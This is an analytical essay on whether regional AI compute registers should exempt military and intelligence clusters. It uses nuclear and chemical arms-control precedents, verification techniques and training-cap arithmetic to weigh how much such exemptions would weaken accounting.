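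A compute regime could also avoid a gap in Euratom's accounts, which never showed the weapons plutonium that France and Britain made outside safeguards. Armies buy their AI chips from the same few suppliers as banks do, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If suppliers had to report every delivery into the region, a chip bought for an army would enter the accounts on arrival and leave them the same day under the defense exemption. These exits would add up to nearly the whole military stock, except for chips that armies rented or imported through a third country. A defense ministry that wanted to keep its total secret might therefore insist that its direct purchases stay out of the accounts.

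The main objection to exclusion is that the regional body would lose all knowledge of how a cluster is used. A company that wanted to train an unreported model could host a token military project and ask the ministry to classify the whole cluster as defense. The regional body would see a large amount of compute leave its accounts and could ask why, but it would have no later records with which to challenge the answer.

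Governments favor exclusion, as the AI Act shows, but verification researchers generally start from the opposite premise. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. They call this assumption pessimistic and use it to test whether their methods would work in hard cases, not to predict that governments will agree to such treaties.

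### A declared total without inspectors

Under this arrangement the defense ministry would report its stock in H100-equivalents, perhaps once a year, and no inspector would visit. The regional body could keep the figure confidential, as the Commission does with the energy use of individual data centers. Britain did something similar for plutonium when it published the size of its military stock. The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also exchanged inventories of their largest warships.

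The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American research group behind the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, includes a fuller version in its plan for reaching that agreement in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centers, but not model weights or algorithms.

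The region could check a ministry's declared total against sellers' records. Suppose suppliers' records show that defense customers in one country received 60,000 H100-equivalents over five years, and the ministry declares 45,000. The ministry would have to explain the other 15,000, which it may have scrapped, lent to a university or hidden. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, and suggest that international inspectors check samples of the sales data. The regime would also need a rule for who reports rented chips. If an air force rents 3,900 chips from a cloud company, the region could count them twice, or miss them because each party leaves the reporting to the other.

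Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, which makes a declaration binding before anyone reads it. The ministry writes one line for each site, with its address and number of chips, and adds a long random number to each line. It then runs the list through a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and gives the regional body only the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the list, and the ministry can't change a line without changing the fingerprint. With a suitable structure, the ministry can reveal a single line years later and prove that it was there from the start, while the other lines stay secret.

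This would reveal some kinds of cheating more easily than others. Suppose the list has 40 sites and the ministry has understated the chips at five of them. If inspectors may open eight lines at random and check them, they have a 69 percent chance of picking at least one false line. The sample can't include a site that the ministry left off the list. But if satellite pictures show an unexplained hall with its own substation, the inspectors can ask the ministry to open the line for that address, and a missing line would be evidence of concealment. Harack and colleagues favor agreements built on declarations because a verifier then needs to find only one discrepancy.

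Checking a line of the declaration means admitting someone to the site, so the ministry may refuse just when the check matters. Without site visits, the declaration can be checked only against sales records and other countries' intelligence. Ministries may also object that the total is secret. That objection is weaker for chips than for plutonium, because a plutonium total reveals the rough number of warheads. A stock of 45,000 chips could be used for logistics, codebreaking or airflow simulations, and the total doesn't show which.

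### Article 39 rewritten for a data center

Article 39, Euratom's rule for French sites with both civil and defense work, is the most detailed model for the air force's hall. No published proposal appears to apply it to computing, but most of its clauses have a natural counterpart there.

| Euratom rule for France | Version for a data center |
|---|---|
| Plants, parts of plants and material assigned to defense are outside the rules | Buildings, halls and chips assigned to defense are outside the rules, and the rest of the building stays in |
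| For plants and material "liable to be assigned" to defense, the Commission and France agree on procedures, which may not block checks on civil material | For cloud capacity that a ministry has reserved but not yet used, the regional body and the government agree on procedures, which may not block checks on civil customers |
| A plant that alternates between civil and defense work describes its design in advance | An operator that switches a cluster between civil and military jobs files its layout in advance and records meter readings at every switch |
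| A plant that does both at once has the same duties, with exceptions for national security | The operator files the layout without the inside of the military hall, which has its own power meter and network connection |
| Civil material is under the ordinary rules on records, monthly reports and yearly counts | The operator lists civil chips by serial number, reports movements and hours of use monthly, and counts the chips yearly |
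| Agreed procedures cover storage and decommissioning | Spare and broken chips stay on the books until someone certifies their destruction |
| Other records may replace shipping documents, case by case | A supplier's confirmation may replace a delivery note that names a military unit |

Scher and colleagues have the same rule for broken chips, because a thief could otherwise write off working ones as scrap. The data center version can also easily avoid the 2025 regulation's gap over design changes. It should require the operator to report in advance any wall, cable or power line that moves the boundary between the civil and military parts.

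Changeovers between military and civil use should be clean, because the military will want to wipe any data left in a chip's memory before civil customers return. In practice the alternating clause would mostly cover unclassified work, since switching to classified work is slow. Classified work would usually fall under the clause for sites that do military and civil work at the same time.

The harder problem is that a company could falsely label civil work as military. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s does civil work for 20 days a month and air force work for ten. At 40 percent of peak speed, it performs about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations in those ten days. A company that booked its own training run as air force work could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three months, and its civil accounts would show no discrepancy. False booking at a plutonium line can hide only small amounts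 before civil customers notice a shortfall, but a data center's civil customers would lose nothing, because the military account has no fixed size. The air force would have to confirm the hours booked in its name, which Article 39 doesn't require of the French defense authorities. A monthly figure countersigned by the ministry would be enough, though it would disclose how much the air force used the cluster.

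Article 39 also makes an exception for one country, France. No EU member has renounced military computing the way Germany renounced nuclear weapons, so a compute version of the article would need up to 27 sets of agreed procedures. Each government would compare its terms with its neighbors'. If the procedures stayed as secret as the French ones, outsiders couldn't tell whether all 27 defined the exemption the same way.

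*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against putting AI data centers on sensitive military land, because it is harder to inspect sites and track chips when a visit might expose secrets. Harack and colleagues give the same advice about sites that hold advanced weapons or the equipment to make and maintain them. A government that had put chips on such a site and later wanted to join an agreement might have to move them first. The American offer of Energy Department land to AI companies conflicts with this advice, since one of the four sites, Savannah River, also handles tritium for American warheads.

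Separation also has a drawback, because a hall that moves to its own building can drop out of the civil records. The advice to separate makes sense if inspectors will eventually visit the military building, or if the building at least appears in a declared total. Otherwise, separation would protect the air force's secrets but leave the accounts incomplete.

### Managed access and yes-or-no instruments

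The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspectors can enter a secret site without learning its secrets. Any member may demand a challenge inspection, a surprise visit to a suspected site in another member state. Under the convention's managed access rules, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let the inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present. If it closes an area, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means.

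Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, has since held exercises with member states. But no state is known to have demanded a real challenge inspection. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and concluded that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They want unusual readings from monitoring equipment to trigger inspections automatically.

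AI proposals have borrowed the idea of challenge inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let members request them at facilities they suspect of exceeding compute limits. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours and let officials search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But an inspection would need the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own military data center. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A regional regime that wanted to reach military clusters would do better to copy that rule.

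A visit can establish how many chips a hall contains. For the count, the host could cover the labels on the racks, turn off the screens and let the inspector pick 50 racks to open. But a visit can't establish what the chips did last month. Chemical weapons leave traces in soil and drains, so the chemical convention can give a host up to 108 hours before inspectors get inside the perimeter. A data center operator, however, can delete logs in minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use today but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Checks on use therefore need an instrument that stays in the hall and whose readings don't expose the work.

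The United States, Russia and the IAEA designed such an instrument for plutonium. In September 1996 they began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify material the two countries had removed from their weapons programs. Some of it was still shaped as warhead parts, and its exact mass, form and mix of isotopes were secret. An ordinary measurement would have revealed information about weapon design to inspectors from other countries.

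The solution was an information barrier. Staff put a closed container into a chamber fitted with neutron and gamma-ray detectors. The gamma rays indicate the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, which shows whether the plutonium is weapon-grade. Combining that ratio with the neutron count gives the mass. A shielded computer compares the results with agreed thresholds, then erases the results. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each question, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. After a green result, the inspector seals the container, and from then on ordinary seals and cameras are enough.

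American laboratories demonstrated equipment of this kind to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real weapon component. Russian weapon scientists built their own system at Sarov and demonstrated it in 2009. The three parties had already ended the initiative in September 2002, with the main technical questions answered and a model legal agreement largely drafted. No agreement followed, because neither country was obliged to submit material and the governments in Washington and Moscow at the time had little interest in doing so. The parties had also not settled which material the two countries would submit, who would pay, and on what terms a state could take material back.

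Inspectors did use a simpler instrument under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the base, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Both sides already wanted this narrow question settled. Verifying warheads themselves is still a research problem, as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) illustrates, and past agreements between Washington and Moscow concentrated on missiles and bombers instead.

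One narrow question about the air force's hall would be whether its chips are taking part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose a way to check this without access to code or data. The operator wires the chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link, about 1 megabit a second, to everything outside. Running a model needs little outside traffic, because only users' text goes in and answers come out. They estimate that a Meta model with 405 billion parameters would need at most 85 kilobytes a second for each group, which the slow link can carry.

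Training that model across many groups requires far more communication between them. Each group takes about six seconds to process a batch of data, then must send its updates for all the parameters, roughly 812 gigabytes. Over the slow link, one exchange would take 75 days. A single group could still train alone, but at 40 percent of peak speed it would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the cables and putting cameras on the network switches.

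The check has two weaknesses. First, the hall occasionally needs a fast connection to load a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows one about every 48 hours, which gives a cheater a regular opportunity to cheat. Second, the check works only for a hall that runs finished models. If the air force wants to train a model further on classified data using thousands of chips, the limit would stop the work that the hall exists to do.

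Measuring electricity use would interfere less. Sensors on the power supply would feed a sealed computer, which would estimate how hard the chips had worked and report only whether the month's total was below an agreed limit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests part of this idea on one Nvidia H200, using recordings of its supply current during training, answering users and other work, with some training hidden inside declared service to users. A test on one chip doesn't show that the method would work in a hall of 3,900 whose owner may be trying to mislead the sensors. Busy chips also draw power whatever they are doing, so a month of weather simulation could exceed the limit.

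Baker and colleagues would therefore combine electrical sensors with a second check. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides have examined and can physically guard, and confirms that the declared jobs add up to the total that the sensors suggest. They describe six layers of verification, any of which could in principle work alone:

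- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- electrical and other physical sensors
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They propose protecting secrets by analyzing the data confidentially, vetting and constraining the monitoring devices, and leaving small clusters alone. They expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research advances.

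They cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they suggest that the practical threshold might be hundreds of thousands. At that level the air force's hall would be too small to be covered, even without a defense clause. One rule they consider would restrict large models specialized for military purposes, for instance by limiting the use of weapons data in training. They concede that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks, and the rule would not cover those models.

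The layers that depend on people are available soonest but suit secret sites least. Harack and colleagues judge that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as university research, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where the state can pick loyal staff, keep the rest uninformed and threaten anyone who wavers. Scher and colleagues hope that people working on a dangerous project inside a military facility may fear it enough to report it. Staff might do so if they believed the project threatened their own lives, but they are less likely to report an ordinary breach of an accounting rule, such as an understated number of chips.

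Yes-or-no answers reveal little individually but can reveal a lot together. If an inspector could choose a new threshold for each question, ten answers would be enough to narrow the size of a stock of up to 100,000 chips to a range of about 100. The parties would have to fix the questions and thresholds in advance and limit how often the inspector may ask.

The owner and the inspector would also both have to trust the inspection device. The owner will worry that it stores more than it shows, and the inspector will worry that the owner has built it to show a green light regardless of what it measures. For plutonium, engineers let visitors see the raw readings from unclassified samples but only the indicator lights for classified ones. A data center could do the same with a public model and a public data set before the classified work starts. Showing that the device treats public and classified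 work alike would be harder than it was for plutonium, because software can recognize a test more easily than a neutron detector can.

Harack and colleagues suggest that a state might allow checks on how it ran a model only after an agreed delay, when the military value of the information has faded. An air force could deposit a fingerprint of its monthly log now and disclose the log in three years. It couldn't change the log undetected in the meantime, but the regional body would learn of a breach three years late, which in AI may be too late to respond.

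Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on the computations in data centers but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to allow only limited verification of AI inside weapons such as drones, because inspecting a device would reveal too much and its owner could change the software the next day. Military data centers are therefore easier to verify than military AI as a whole. The Trilateral Initiative suggests that the remaining obstacle may be a lack of willingness, because its instruments worked and the governments still didn't use them.

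### No exemption

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues contains no military exemption. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task, which they think would probably cause human extinction. Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and that other members monitor. Governments would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A set of chips with a lot of memory would also count, even if its speed is below the limit.

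The draft limits the use of compute as well as counting it. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For models that existed before the agreement, further training is limited to 10²³ FLOP. The air force's hall, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would pass 10²² FLOP in under two hours and 10²⁴ in about a week. A regional regime could adopt the register without the bans, since the regime's purpose would be to keep accounts.

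The one difference for military sites is that the technical body running the system may adapt its methods to how sensitive a facility is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter rules for their visits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that they may own more than 16 H100s for purposes unrelated to AI. They still insist on verifying that these sites aren't doing prohibited work. They also concede that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if members saw them as unfair. West Germany made a similar complaint in the Euratom talks.

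The rules on training data are stricter than the rules on access to the building. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the government must show the technical body all the training code and data and estimate how much computation the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Staff see the data under supervision, with access logs and protection against copying, and may review it on site. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. According to the commentary, these safeguards are meant to protect classified data, among other things. If a government withholds too much, the technical body may refuse the run.

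Another article weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, unfiltered. A European air force could protect its classified data only by having the body view it on site and take nothing away. Any report the body wrote about the data would still go to both countries.

A regional version could replace the American and Chinese inspectors with the region's own, but rules on shared intelligence could limit what they see. Under the usual terms, an agency that receives information from an ally may not pass it on without the ally's permission, sometimes not even to an oversight body. This condition stays with the data, much as a supplier's condition stays with uranium. If the air force trained its model partly on American intelligence, it couldn't lawfully show the whole data set to a European inspector without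 American permission.

In the EU, a rule without any exemption would also conflict with the treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Governments would probably have to accept the rule in a new agreement among themselves, because a Commission regulation would face an immediate challenge. Even then, inspectors might be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few people would have both the skill to check a military training run and a security clearance from the country that conducts it.

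Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggest the reverse of Euratom's arrangement, with monitoring of the compute used for military AI and none for civil development. Participating countries would share tamper-resistant equipment that checks how much compute their military projects use. Limits on general-purpose AI are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and competition, and a purely military rule would avoid many of these problems. Fujimoto and Benz also hypothesize that computing power predicts specific dangers more reliably in military systems than in general-purpose ones, and they call for research to test this.

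*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips built to prove what they have done. It suggests that states might verify claims about known military systems and skip civil computing, if they trust their intelligence services to find every relevant military site. The paper warns that some dangerous military uses may not need an easily found site and could run on civil chips.

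That warning is also a serious difficulty for Fujimoto and Benz. An air force that bought a finished commercial model and ran it in a small hall would report very little compute, however capable the model was. Fujimoto and Benz expect verification to be harder than it is for biological weapons, where decades of negotiation have produced no inspection system, partly because civil and military research look so alike.

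## Would such exemptions hollow out regional compute accounting?

Exempting military and intelligence clusters would barely affect some uses of a compute register but ruin others, so the damage depends more on what a government wants the register for than on how many chips it leaves out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between a national regulator, which puts duties on companies inside its borders, and a treaty body, which has to check states. They need quite different things from the same hardware controls, and a regional body like Euratom does some of both jobs.

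Suppose a region holds 1 million H100-equivalents and its members exempt 5 percent, or 50,000, for defense and intelligence. The 5 percent is invented, because nobody outside government knows the real share. The region might use its register to publish capacity statistics, enforce safety rules on civil developers, prove that civil chips stay in their declared use, or cap the size of any training run.

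### Statistics and civil safety rules

The register would remain useful for statistics despite the exemption. It would list 950,000 chips, and an economist who knew only that the exempt share lay between 2 and 8 percent could put the true total between about 969,000 and 1,033,000. Estimates of computation based on installed capacity already have a wider range than that, because large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

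Exemptions would distort trends more than totals. If the real stock grew by 10 percent in a year while the exempt share rose from 5 to 8 percent, the register would grow by only 6.5 percent, from 950,000 to 1,012,000. A footnote giving the exempt share to the nearest percent would fix this. The region could also label the series as civil. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) did the same with its survey of AI rules, which leaves out defense.

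Safety rules for civil developers would also still work, provided that those developers stayed out of the exempt clusters. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the company that places a model on the market, so a regulator can enforce them without knowing what an air force does with its own chips. But a large civil training run would fit easily into an exempt cluster's spare time. The 50,000 chips could reach the act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under five days, or about 1.3 percent of a year, so a ministry could host a favored contractor's run with little disruption to its own work.

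The regulator would find out only when the company sold the model, and would then have to rely on the company's statement of how much computation it had used. This weakness is limited, because the company would still face penalties for lying and the regulator could test the model itself.

### Missing chips and exempt chips

Proving that civil chips stay in their declared use is the aim closest to Euratom's, and the result depends on whether the military declares its total number of chips. Suppose smugglers have taken 3,000 chips out of civil data centers, and inspectors compare suppliers' records with the chips they can find.

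| Entry | If the military declares its total | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered and not scrapped | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chips found in civil data centers | 947,000 | 947,000 |
| Chips declared as exempt | 50,000 | Unknown |
| Chips nobody can explain | 3,000 | Anything from 0 to 53,000 |

With a declared total, inspectors can tell that 3,000 chips are missing. At half their peak speed, those smuggled chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 78 days. Without a declared total, inspectors can't distinguish a missing chip from an exempt one, or rule out that all 53,000 are in military hands. The survey of twenty jurisdictions had the same problem with secret rules on military AI, whose absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

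The IAEA's rule on submarine fuel avoids this problem because the state must report the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, along with any exports (*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, 1972). The agency's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting. It may not involve classified knowledge of the military activity or relate to how the military uses the material. Under a compute version, a ministry would report the number and type of its chips and any it had sent abroad, but not the jobs they run.

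The same document defines the purpose of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities. The significant quantity of plutonium is always 8 kilograms, but for chips it would depend on how long a thief could use them before the next count. Running at half their peak speed, about 640 H100s can reach 10²⁵ operations in a year, while reaching it in 30 days takes about 7,800. A region with a million chips that counted them once a year would therefore have to notice 640 missing, which clerical errors could easily hide. With monthly counts, it would only have to notice a gap about twelve times as large. But if the region knew only that the military held between 40,000 and 60,000 chips, that 20,000-chip uncertainty would hide even the larger gap.

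### A cap on any training run

An exemption does the most damage when the register exists to enforce a limit on training. The arithmetic for the exempt chips goes as follows:

1. One H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 50,000 perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁹.
2. At half utilization, they perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ a second.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day.
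4. They reach 10²⁵ in about 4.7 days and 10²⁶ in about 47.

Half utilization is a common assumption. Scher and colleagues use it to estimate what training runs cost, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times above. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The exempt chips could do that many in less than two days, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

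Koopmanschap and Barten collected the caps in published proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban those above 10²⁵. Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban runs above 10²⁷. The table compares the invented exemption with each cap.

| Cap (FLOP) | Time for the 50,000 exempt chips to reach it | Chips that could reach it in 90 days | Share of the region's chips |
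|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 11 hours | 260 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ | 4.7 days | 2,600 | 0.26% |
| 10²⁷ | 15 months | 260,000 | 26% |

Leaving 5 percent of chips out of a regional total makes the total 5 percent too low, but those chips may be far more than enough to break a cap on the largest single run. With a cap of 10²⁵, exempting one chip in 380 would be enough to break it within a season. The highest cap would be harder to break, since the exempt chips would need 15 months of uninterrupted work, which gives other governments some time to learn of the run.

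Even a high cap would not stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make a model trained with a given amount of computation more capable every year, so a cap aimed at a fixed level of danger has to fall. An exempt stock of 50,000 chips would therefore become a larger gap in the accounting even if no chips were added. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters, so scattering the chips over many bases would not close the gap.

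A region that wanted to cap compute could exempt military clusters from disclosure but not from the cap. Inspectors would check compliance through managed access, using slow network links or sealed electricity meters, which the defense ministry would have to allow on site.

### How the exempt share could grow

The calculations so far assume that the share stays at 5 percent. It could grow in several ways, and the nuclear record is reassuring about only some of them.

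A government can relabel a civil cluster as military with a single document. Britain stretched the defense label when it kept reactor-grade plutonium out of safeguards until 1998, but its recent withdrawals of weapons-usable material have been tiny, so relabeling did not become routine. AI companies would probably push harder for the military label than nuclear companies did, because it could free them from notification duties, inspections and perhaps a court case over their turbines, whereas a power company gained little from having its plutonium called military. If ten companies each persuaded a ministry to label a cluster of 5,000 chips as military, the exempt share in the example would double.

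Operators who serve both civil and military customers have to divide the work between two accounts. Sellafield did this with plutonium, and Britain's later review found no diversion. Plutonium accounts are somewhat harder to falsify, because a kilogram credited to the army has to be deducted from another account. Unused machine time isn't in anyone's account, so the operator of a half-idle cluster could record its own training run as air force work unless the ministry countersigned the hours.

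Renting could change the share within weeks. If the ministries in the example rented another 30,000 chips for 90 days, the exempt share would rise to 8 percent and then fall back, and an annual count on 31 December would miss the change. During those 90 days, the 80,000 exempt chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nuclear accounting offers a good remedy. Plants in Britain and France record the plutonium they hold for Japan in their own books, even though Japan owns it. A cloud company could likewise keep rented chips on its own books and report each month how many hours it had sold under exempt contracts, so that the regional body could see the share rise and fall.

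The hardest case is a model that someone trains inside an exempt cluster and uses outside it. Inspectors can weigh plutonium that comes back from the military side, but they can't tell from a model's file how much computation went into it, or where. The exempt share of the chips might stay at 5 percent while exempt clusters trained a growing share of the region's best civil models. A rule could require anyone who brings a model out to declare the computation used to train it, with the ministry's signature, but inspectors would have no other measurement to check the declaration against.

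### What outsiders can see

Commercial satellites could still photograph an exempt cluster, since they cover air bases as well as business parks. A regional body could buy the images without asking permission, but how much they reveal depends on the size of the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can mostly find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it stands out because it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which buildings that small rarely have. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-meter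 container.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from one test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, but the sample included only four smaller sites, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already do so. They also warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

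In the example, all 50,000 exempt chips on one base would draw around 50 megawatts, which analysts would probably notice, but ten bases with 5,000 chips each would probably go undetected. A single site just below the detection threshold could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about eight months, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷. Satellite images could therefore help detect violations of the highest proposed cap, at least by sites working alone, but would be little use for the lower caps.

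Electricity records might be more useful within a region than between rivals, because governments can require their own utilities to hand them over. A steady 10-megawatt load is unusual among electricity customers, though smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) caution in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations, and that an owner could put a data center inside a power plant to hide its power use.

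Images also don't show what the chips are doing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch AI estimated that 110,000 chips were working at one site, based partly on the state of the turbines and partly on Elon Musk's posts. Defense ministries disclose less. Outsiders would see the 20-megawatt commercial data center in the earlier example, but they could not identify the air force's hall inside it. They could help most by checking a declared total against the size of the buildings on a ministry's bases.

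### The test ban that left out underground tests

Governments may refuse any regime that lacks a defense exemption. France would not have joined Euratom without one, and the survey of twenty jurisdictions repeatedly found such exemptions in AI law. The realistic alternative to a register that exempts defense may be no register. The nuclear powers faced a similar choice in 1963, when they wanted to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones.

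Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban on nuclear tests needed inspectors on the ground. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground.

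To win over the Senate, President Kennedy promised to use the exemption. His *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) assured them that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward", with the money, staff and equipment it needed. According to Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, the three countries had set off 593 nuclear explosions by the end of 1963, including the two bombs dropped on Japan, and fewer than a quarter were underground. The treaty did not slow their testing, and they set off another 1,199 afterward, all underground.

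Scientists in Japan have measured radioactive fallout every month since 1957. *Temporal variations of 90Sr and 137Cs in atmospheric depositions* (Kinase, Adachi and colleagues, 2020) reports that cesium-137 fallout peaked in June 1963 and began to decline after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The decline was slower than it might have been, because France and China did not join and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Underground tests also sometimes leaked. Still, judged by fallout, the treaty was a success, even though it did not stop the development of new warheads.

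A compute register with a defense exemption would probably divide opinion in the same way. It could give a region good civil statistics and workable safety rules while military training runs continued as before. Kennedy defended the 1963 bargain by arguing that the United States would be safer under it than with unlimited testing by both sides, even allowing for what others might learn from underground or illegal tests. Supporters of a partial compute regime could likewise argue that governments are better off knowing about most of the chips than about none.

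Governments have tried for decades to close the gap for underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit them to 150 kilotons, but the protocol for verifying that limit dates from 1990. President Jimmy Carter sought a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed. Governments concluded one in 1996, which has still not taken effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by the head of an American advocacy group, 188 states have signed it, but nine whose ratification it needs have not ratified. Small underground explosions are still the hardest to rule out. This year the United States accused China of a very small test in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, and the on-site inspections that might help to settle the matter can't begin until the treaty is in force.

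The partial ban may have made it easier to delay a complete one, since it removed the fallout that had most alarmed the public and left weapons laboratories with a program to defend. But the talks had already failed over inspections, so holding out probably would not have produced a complete ban sooner. For compute, the practical lesson is that the exemption should not be permanent. A clause requiring governments to renew it every few years, or to declare totals from the start, would make later negotiations easier.

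### A regional rule without Washington or Beijing

Europe would also have to decide whether to bind its own armed forces when the two leading AI powers do not bind theirs. A regional cap on training would stop European laboratories and armies from training large models, but no one else. The five largest data centers by compute on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than the entire invented region, and at half utilization could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

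Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion about countries far stronger in AI than any in Europe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that even a pact between the United States and China would fail within perhaps a couple of years unless all other countries joined. The 1963 test ban treaty could work without every country because the three that led it had carried out 593 of the 602 nuclear explosions by then. Under a European compute cap, most training would take place in countries the cap didn't cover.

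Europe could offer advance notice of large training runs instead of limiting them. Daley describes an agreement in which the United States and China would declare such runs in advance, with no limit on their size. He thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that is behind might welcome the agreement, while the leader would see little reason to reveal its position. European governments are behind, so they have reason to want such an agreement but little power to bring it about.

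Accounting is different because it requires a member state to give up some secrecy but no computing power. From 1958, Euratom's members accepted inspections that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union then allowed at its own plants, largely because the United States would not otherwise have sold them nuclear material. No supplier currently makes a European chip register a condition of sale. The EU could still require companies that sell chips in its market to report their deliveries, which would cover the civil stock whether or not Washington and Beijing approved.

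Military totals would be harder to obtain. European armed forces could object to telling the Commission the size of their clusters when nobody knows the size of the Pentagon's. A promise of confidentiality might persuade governments to declare their totals, but it would not persuade them to accept a limit. Any member that did accept one would probably want an escape clause, similar to Kennedy's policy of keeping the United States ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke the test ban treaty. With no American or Chinese limit in place, a European government could invoke such a clause immediately.
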